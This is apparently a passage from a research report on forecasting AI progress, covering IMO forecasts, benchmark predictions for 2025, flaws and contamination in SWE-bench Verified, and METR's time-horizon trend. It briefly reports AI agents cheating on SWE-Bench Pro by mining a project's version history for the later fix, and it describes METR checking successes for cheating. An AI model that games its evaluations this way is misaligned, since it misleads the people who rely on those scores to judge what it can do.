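The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for high-school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, and human judges mark each proof out of seven points. After Minerva, the Metaculus forecast for the first AI gold medal moved from about ten years away to about seven, but the medal took three years.

The researchers Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly debated in late 2021 whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden jumps, and looked for events on which their forecasts differed. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI system would be able to win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano thought that progress generally follows foreseeable trends, and in 2021 nothing visible pointed to a gold medal within four years. Yudkowsky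 trusted such trends less, so an early medal would surprise him less, though he did not claim to know when it would come.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought the event unlikely, and the bet could only be a weak test of their views. Christiano wrote in early 2022 that if it happened, Yudkowsky should get one bit of credit. One bit means the event was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be closer to right about AI progress should then move to odds of two to one for Yudkowsky, or about 67%. By the same rule, the tournament's domain experts, who gave the event a probability of 8.6%, should get nearly two bits more credit than its superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%.

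In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of that year's six Olympiad problems, just enough for a gold medal. That settled the forecasts, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the results revealed little about new AI capabilities. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is what he calls brutal. He rated the five solved problems 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. He rated the sixth 50, and no model found even its correct final answer.

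Models had already solved harder problems than those five. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system, solved four of six Olympiad problems, including one rated 40. In May 2025 Google reported that one of its general models had solved a problem rated 30 from the American championship. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 one had only one, so the contest did not test whether the models could solve a hard problem of the usual difficulty. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Each model could submit only one solution to each problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

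The gold medal came sooner than Christiano thought likely, which favours Yudkowsky's higher estimate in their 2021 disagreement. But progress over the preceding year came in fairly small steps, from a silver-level result in July 2024 to problems of medium difficulty the following spring and then to gold, so someone extending the trend from mid-2024 would not have been surprised. The 2021 and 2022 forecasts failed mainly because the forecasters could not foresee the methods that later produced those steps. Christiano separately gave AI a 4% chance of solving an Olympiad's hardest problem by 2025, and the gold-level models failed to solve the hardest problem at the Olympiad they attempted.

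That barrier fell a year later, when several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the Olympiad of July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). That October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus, and mathematicians had been unable to settle it since 1991.

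## SWE-bench Verified and the one-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasts of AI scores for the end of 2025 were much more accurate than the 2021 forecasts for the MATH test. A group of 421 people forecast the best scores on five tests. Two of their median forecasts were almost exact, and the worst was 20 percentage points too low. They also underestimated the revenue of AI companies by almost half. The best known of the five tests was SWE-bench Verified, a programming test created by OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the test no longer measured progress.

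### The AI Digest survey

The website AI Digest collected the forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Epoch AI reviewed them a year later. Most respondents had come to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so this was not a typical group. They forecast the best score by the end of 2025 on these tests:

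- RE-Bench, made by the evaluation group METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor. A score of 0 matches the code that the model starts with, and 1 matches human experts.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python software projects.
- Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in programs.
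- OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

| Test | Starting score | Starting score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
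| OSWorld | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Three starting scores changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people answered before the announcement and 275 after it. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* notes that the later forecasts were generally higher. On FrontierMath, the earlier group's median was too low and the later group's was somewhat too high. The overall median was almost exact partly because these errors cancelled out. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was only 18.7%.

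A forecast that scores would stay where they were after o3 would have been 47 points too low on Cybench, 48 on OSWorld and 17 on FrontierMath. The survey's median forecasts were far more accurate on those three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was only slightly more accurate, at 7 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 9 points too low.

Some respondents also gave an interval they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the test, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained it, and the average over the five tests was 81%. This is good calibration, but it is based on only five outcomes.

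### Why the forecasts missed

The largest miss was on Cybench. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the error. Some respondents had noted that the tasks were hard but had not extended the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny, but the companies reported them anyway.

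OSWorld was the next largest miss. People with low forecasts tended to argue that the tasks required a model to understand what was on the screen, and that language models were weak at interpreting images. Few people knew at the time that a model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. The test also changed during the year, because its makers altered most of the tasks in July and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The 24.5% and the 72.6% therefore come from partly different tests.

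SWE-bench Verified was the only test on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents expected it to suit the new reasoning models, and they knew that AI companies were working specifically to raise their scores on it. Some added that a score already at 72% was on the steep part of the S-curve and would soon approach 90%. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that scores had not risen further. It estimated that 5% to 10% of the questions were faulty, which would make the highest achievable score 90% or more.

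A much smaller group made similar errors. Between 8 and 12 people answered each of the same questions in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. Their combined forecasts were closer for OSWorld (70.8%) and Cybench (70.3%) and slightly worse for SWE-bench Verified (89.3%).

### Revenue and timelines

AI Digest also asked for the combined annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast in its survey was $16 billion and the Metaculus group forecast $16.3 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the survey's 80% intervals contained the result, a much lower share than on any of the tests.

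Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suspects that the forecasters did worse on such questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Nardo (2026) likewise argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters of AI have a better record on capabilities than on politics and the economy.

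People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On a scale where higher is better and individuals scored between about −6 and 2, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, a difference that chance could easily explain. The results are therefore no reason to prefer either timeline. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to replace workers can expect scores to rise fast and still expect machines to take a long time to surpass workers.

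Three staff members of the AI Futures Project who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did worst on the questions about SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

### How a GitHub issue becomes a test question

Programmers use the website GitHub to share code and report problems with it, which they call issues. Someone who fixes an issue submits the changed code as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. The first version of SWE-bench (2023) used issues that people had already fixed this way in 12 Python projects.

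OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code. A grading program runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other already passes and should still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

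Many of these tests came from the original pull request, whose author wrote them to check one particular fix, so a different correct fix can fail them. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had experts review 1,699 of the problems, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

That review missed many flaws. OpenAI later examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers looked at each one, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another, the original pull request fixed three issues, and the problem description covers only one of them, but the model has to pass tests for all three.

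The flawed 59.4% of the 138 problems amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full test. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The 2025 record of 80.9% would then be less than 3 points below the maximum, and the forecasters' median of 88% would have been impossible. This may explain why scores stopped short of 90%, which puzzled Epoch AI. A model could still exceed 83.6%, though, if it had memorized the answers to some of the flawed problems.

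### Contamination

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the problem description didn't specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, information from release notes published after the code it was working on. If all 31 successes came from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score, slightly more than the 6 points the record had risen in the previous six months.

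To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the correct fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of the model. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. This method can show that a model saw a problem in training, but it can't measure how much that added to the model's score. A failure to draw out details also doesn't prove that the model never saw the problem.

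A small calculation shows how contamination bends a trend. Suppose a model could solve a share a of the questions without having seen them, and remembers the answers to a random share k. Its score is

s = k + (1 − k)a.

If a rises steadily from 60% to 65% to 70% over two years, while k goes from 0 to 20% in the first year and then stays there, the score goes from 60% to 72% to 76%. The model's real ability grows by 5 points each year, but its score rises by 12 points in the first year and 4 in the second. A forecaster who extended the first year's gain would expect 84% in the second year and might wrongly conclude from the 76% that AI progress had slowed.

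OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the test, now carries the label "Flawed". In February 2026, Epoch AI also made a large upgrade to the software that models use to work on the problems, which is another reason not to treat its older and newer scores as a single series.

### Which solutions maintainers would merge

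Bad solutions can also pass the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the grading program's results with the judgments of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' rates were still about 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the models' solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some were badly written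 or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the issue at all.

Forecasters need to know whether the gap was growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only the models that had set records, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a growing gap. Much like the new ImageNet photographs of 2019, the study gives good reason to distrust the level of SWE-bench scores but little reason to distrust how fast they rose.

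The comparison disadvantaged the models in one respect, because they had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

### SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierCode

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider set of projects, but it withdrew that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Scores can still exceed 70% because the tests in some broken tasks check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

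Models could also find answers while taking the test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents agents that exploited a project's version history, which can contain the later fix. The center hid the history and cut off network access to stop this. A record of the agent's actions reveals such cheating, which checks for memorized answers would miss.

Both tests took their tasks automatically from old pull requests. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode in June 2026. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers instead wrote tasks for it based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote down what would make a solution good enough to merge.

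According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each solution earns points from a weighted list of criteria, but it gets zero if it fails any criterion that the maintainer marked as essential or if the agent looked up the solution online. The result is averaged over five attempts. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the solutions were good enough to merge. For example, if every solution that met the essential criteria earned 80% of the points, about 63% of solutions would have to meet those criteria to produce a score of 50%.

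Scores on the new test soon rose. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that an earlier Claude model scored around 10% on the test's hardest part and Claude Fable 5 scored about 30%. Cognition's engineers first suspected a bug, then found that the model was also much better in their daily work.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, less than five months after the first. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. It also puts more weight on what a programmer should infer without being told. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the model should fix both.

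Version 2.0 separates models better than version 1.1. Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the old version scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new one. Two weeks later, Anthropic reported a new best score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Tuning to a test

A company can raise a score without training on the test's questions, either by training its model on many similar tasks or by choosing among training methods according to how much they improve the score. The score then rises faster than the ability the test is meant to measure, and its trend steepens. Forecasts of the score may still be good, since this tuning is as predictable as other work. The people who expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies were targeting it had counted on this kind of tuning.

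Researchers can detect tuning by comparing results on the targeted test with results on a new test of the same ability. Cognition, which trains models as well as making benchmarks, offers an example. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents a coding model built by further training Kimi K3, an openly available Chinese model. The table compares both models with GPT-6 Astra on older and newer versions of FrontierCode and of Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a text command line.

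| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 42.8% |

SWE-2 is 3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the older Terminal-Bench and 31 points behind on the newer one. This pattern suggests tuning to the older test, though saturation of that test could also produce it. FrontierCode 1.1 was not close to saturation, yet SWE-2's deficit there still grew from 3 points to 19.

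Kimi K3 lost about as many points as SWE-2 on both newer tests, and SWE-2's lead over it grew slightly. That lead should have shrunk if Cognition's extra training had mainly taught SWE-2 to do well on the older versions, so the cause of the drop was probably already present in Kimi K3. It could be earlier tuning by Kimi K3's developer or a weakness on larger and less clearly described tasks. Researchers would need new tasks that are no harder than the old ones to tell which.

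### The 2026 survey and the expert panel

AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its forecasts are for the end of the year, so nobody can score them fully yet.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives early results, including forecasts of the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

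The forecast for 2030 looks too cautious even to someone who doesn't know the result. A rise from 14% to 33% is 1.1 in log-odds, or 0.28 a year. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose 0.51 in 2025, even counting from o3's score and with many broken questions limiting the gain. Scores on Cybench and OSWorld each rose about 2.1. A panel that had looked up the recent pace of progress on other tests would have needed a special reason to expect such slow progress on this one.

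Progress in mathematics also came earlier than experts had forecast. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. That outcome is consistent with a 60% forecast. But if the experts thought the event equally likely in every year, 60% by 2040 implies a chance of only about 6% a year, so it came much sooner than they had reason to expect.

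Many of the panel's other questions concern 2030 or 2040. In the meantime, the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to repeat some of them to see how opinions change, starting with one about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts had underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He says the leaders' six-month predictions typically took six to 18 months to come true. He counts his own forecasts from March 2025 among those that were too slow. The AI Digest respondents fit this pattern fairly well. They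 expected faster progress than most experts, but their forecasts were still below the results on four of the five tests, two of them only narrowly.

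## METR's time horizon: a trend in the length of tasks

A score on SWE-bench Verified cannot exceed 100%, and it does not directly show how large the solved problems were. In March 2025 METR, the evaluation group behind RE-Bench, proposed a measure without these limits, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its later estimates of the doubling time range from about three months to six and a half, depending on the tasks and the period.

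### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks and the people who do them. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can mark. The method has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If there is no reliable human time, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.
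2. Each model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for successes that came from cheating.
3. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%.

Alexander Barry gives the equation of the curve in an analysis for METR (2026):

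p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the chance of success, t the task's length, h the model's horizon and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. In log-odds the curve is a straight line, β(ln h − ln t), so doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount whether it goes from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

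For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Task length | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails nearly a fifth of one-hour tasks. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work by itself, since models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. A model with a 50% success rate overall can still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

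The people in step 1 start each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would. Someone who already knew the software would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't cover everything an experienced employee does in two hours.

### Where the tasks run out

The horizon has no fixed ceiling, because a task can always be longer, but the set of tasks limits what METR can measure. By early 2026 the set had 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR can locate the 50% point well only if there are plenty of tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model fails. Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the length of those tasks, and the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

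This had begun to happen by the time METR tested Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry found that if he changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures on them flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

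A few tasks can also change the result a lot. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The next month it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on the model's ability from the results, but judged the advance to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. Like SWE-bench Verified, METR's tasks could no longer fully measure the strongest models, though METR could extend its scale by adding longer tasks.

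### Estimates from March 2025 to November 2026

METR has changed its tasks twice since the first estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives the results of the first revision. The latest estimates are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Published | Tasks | Models covered | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
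| March 2025 | 170 | from 2019 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 228 | from 2019 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | 228 | from 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | 228 | from 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | new, harder tasks added | up to late 2026 | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

The January figures show growth speeding up, but part of the speed-up came from the revised task set. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimated horizons of two older models, both versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raising those of the more recent GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR considers the new set better overall, but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measures a slightly different trend.

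The revision also more than doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or more, from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and the most recent models' horizons, along with any estimate of how fast horizons are growing, depend heavily on them.

Some of the acceleration is probably real. Epoch AI also found a speed-up on three measures of AI progress, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Programs can also check METR's tasks, so the faster trend is weaker evidence about work that programs can't check.

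According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which need judgment. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

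The 27-hour horizon is well above what the first published trend implied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to 8 hours by November 2026. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the measure, regards the trend's slope and the date it reaches one month of work (167 hours) as the most important results of the original study. In that study, the date was 2030. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach one month of work around September 2027.

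### A one-year extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes on the January 2026 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) in a year. For D = 131, the factor is 2^2.79 = 6.9, and 320 minutes becomes about 37 hours. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other two doubling times and for both ends of the interval.

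| Doubling time | Starting from 170 minutes | Starting from 320 minutes | Starting from 729 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | 10 hours | 19 hours | 44 hours |
| 131 days | 20 hours | 37 hours | 84 hours |
| 89 days | 49 hours | 92 hours | 209 hours |

The choice of doubling time changes the central forecast almost fivefold, and uncertainty about the starting point changes each forecast by a factor of more than four. All three doubling times came from the same publication, so a forecaster in January 2026 could have defended any forecast from 10 to 209 hours.

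At face value, the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 falls between the central forecasts for doubling times of 196 and 131 days, and well below the forecast for 89 days. Rising from 320 minutes to 27 hours in a year takes 2.3 doublings, or about one every five months. But Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. If their trend ran smoothly up to 27 hours, the best model a year earlier would have had a horizon of only about 2.7 hours on their tasks, half of what METR had estimated for Opus 4.5.

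The most likely explanation for the gap is that tasks of the same nominal length are harder in the new set, although uneven growth could also produce it. The January revision had already shifted GPT-5's horizon by 55%, even though the model had not changed. If the gap comes entirely from harder tasks, 27 hours on the new scale equals about 54 hours on the old one, which falls between the forecasts for 131 and 89 days. A fair test of the three forecasts must compare Opus 4.5 and the newest models on the same tasks.

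### Forecasts by Greenblatt and Cotra

In early 2025 there were reasonable arguments that horizons would grow much faster than the trend. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting larger training runs. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that very fast progress might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

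Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days so far in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress was roughly 50% faster than the historical rate, but there had been no very large jump. The causes cited in arguments for a jump were real, but they acted less suddenly than predicted. Six months later, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, so the 8-hour mark had not been far off either.

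Ajeya Cotra (2026) reviewed her 14 January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon at the end of that year in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in February. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, did not take the number literally and relied more on the individual tasks. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of over 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Other AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months. On 5 March she wrote that by the end of the year models would probably have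 a horizon of over 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it.

That revision required the fastest of METR's trends to continue. Over ten months, a 12-hour time horizon grows to about 128 hours if it doubles every 89 days, but to only 60 hours if it doubles every 131 days. The revision also started from an estimate that would have been much lower under other reasonable methods.

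The January forecast looks much better now. Extending the 27 hours at the latest pace gives about 35 hours on 31 December, which is inside Cotra's range of 15 to 40, while 100 hours is almost three times too high. However, both forecasts were about tasks like those in the older set. If 27 hours is equivalent to about 54 hours on that scale, that is a little over one doubling above her January median and a little under one doubling below 100 hours. The evidence then no longer clearly favours the January forecast, and METR's older tasks are too short to settle the question.

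### Exponential growth and its rivals

An exponential trend looks natural on METR's chart because the vertical axis is logarithmic. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that an S-curve described the data just as well as an exponential. They fitted one to the horizons of 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Its inflection point, where growth starts slowing down, was on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

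Comparing those two errors is not fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. A 20% error is about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes, and about one minute for the first GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. Once squared, the first error counts about a thousand times as much as the second. A curve fitted this way follows the last few models closely, and the earlier ones barely affect it.

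The S-curve also implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best models around June 2025, when the inflection point falls, had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. Opus 4.5 had already been measured at 289 minutes on the old tasks when the paper appeared, though its interval reached down to 110. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, which rules out a 200-minute ceiling fairly clearly.

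Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its step-by-step reasoning. In this model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would do so in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. If horizons doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, they would reach about six hours that July. Later results were well above this, and in November horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, so the seven-month exponential was too low as well.

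Their account of the causes is more persuasive than their dates. When techniques multiply each other's effects, a series of S-curves can look like one exponential as long as new techniques keep arriving. In that case, the past trend partly reflects how often breakthroughs came, and a curve fitted to it cannot predict when the next one will come. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and that continued exponential growth is also plausible. METR objects to fitting an S-curve because its ceiling cannot be estimated from early data.

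The choice of curve affects forecasts even among curves that fit equally well. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's results. These are his average dates for two milestones:

| Shape of growth | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
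| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The first three shapes give dates that differ by 10 months for the nearer milestone and by two and a half years for the further one. Moss's 95% intervals overlap a good deal, and he thinks they are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. The latest trend reaches one month of work around September 2027, slightly ahead of his fastest average. That is some evidence against levelling off, but because the tasks changed, it is of little help in distinguishing between the other three shapes.

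Moss also criticised METR's 80% horizons. Tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty, and he argued that METR's figures apply to a task of average difficulty for its length. A model's success rate on a random task would be lower, because very hard tasks reduce it more than easy ones raise it. His analysis put the 80% horizon of one model, probably Opus 4.5, at about 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes. METR staff replied that they fit their curve to every attempt, so it already reflects both easy and hard tasks. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR measured success on average tasks. Barry's more detailed model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so it is unclear whether METR's figures are too high or too low.

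### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, called a spline:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t),

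where α is a model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with one slope for all models. If f is flat over some range, tasks across that range are about equally hard for AI, however long they take people.

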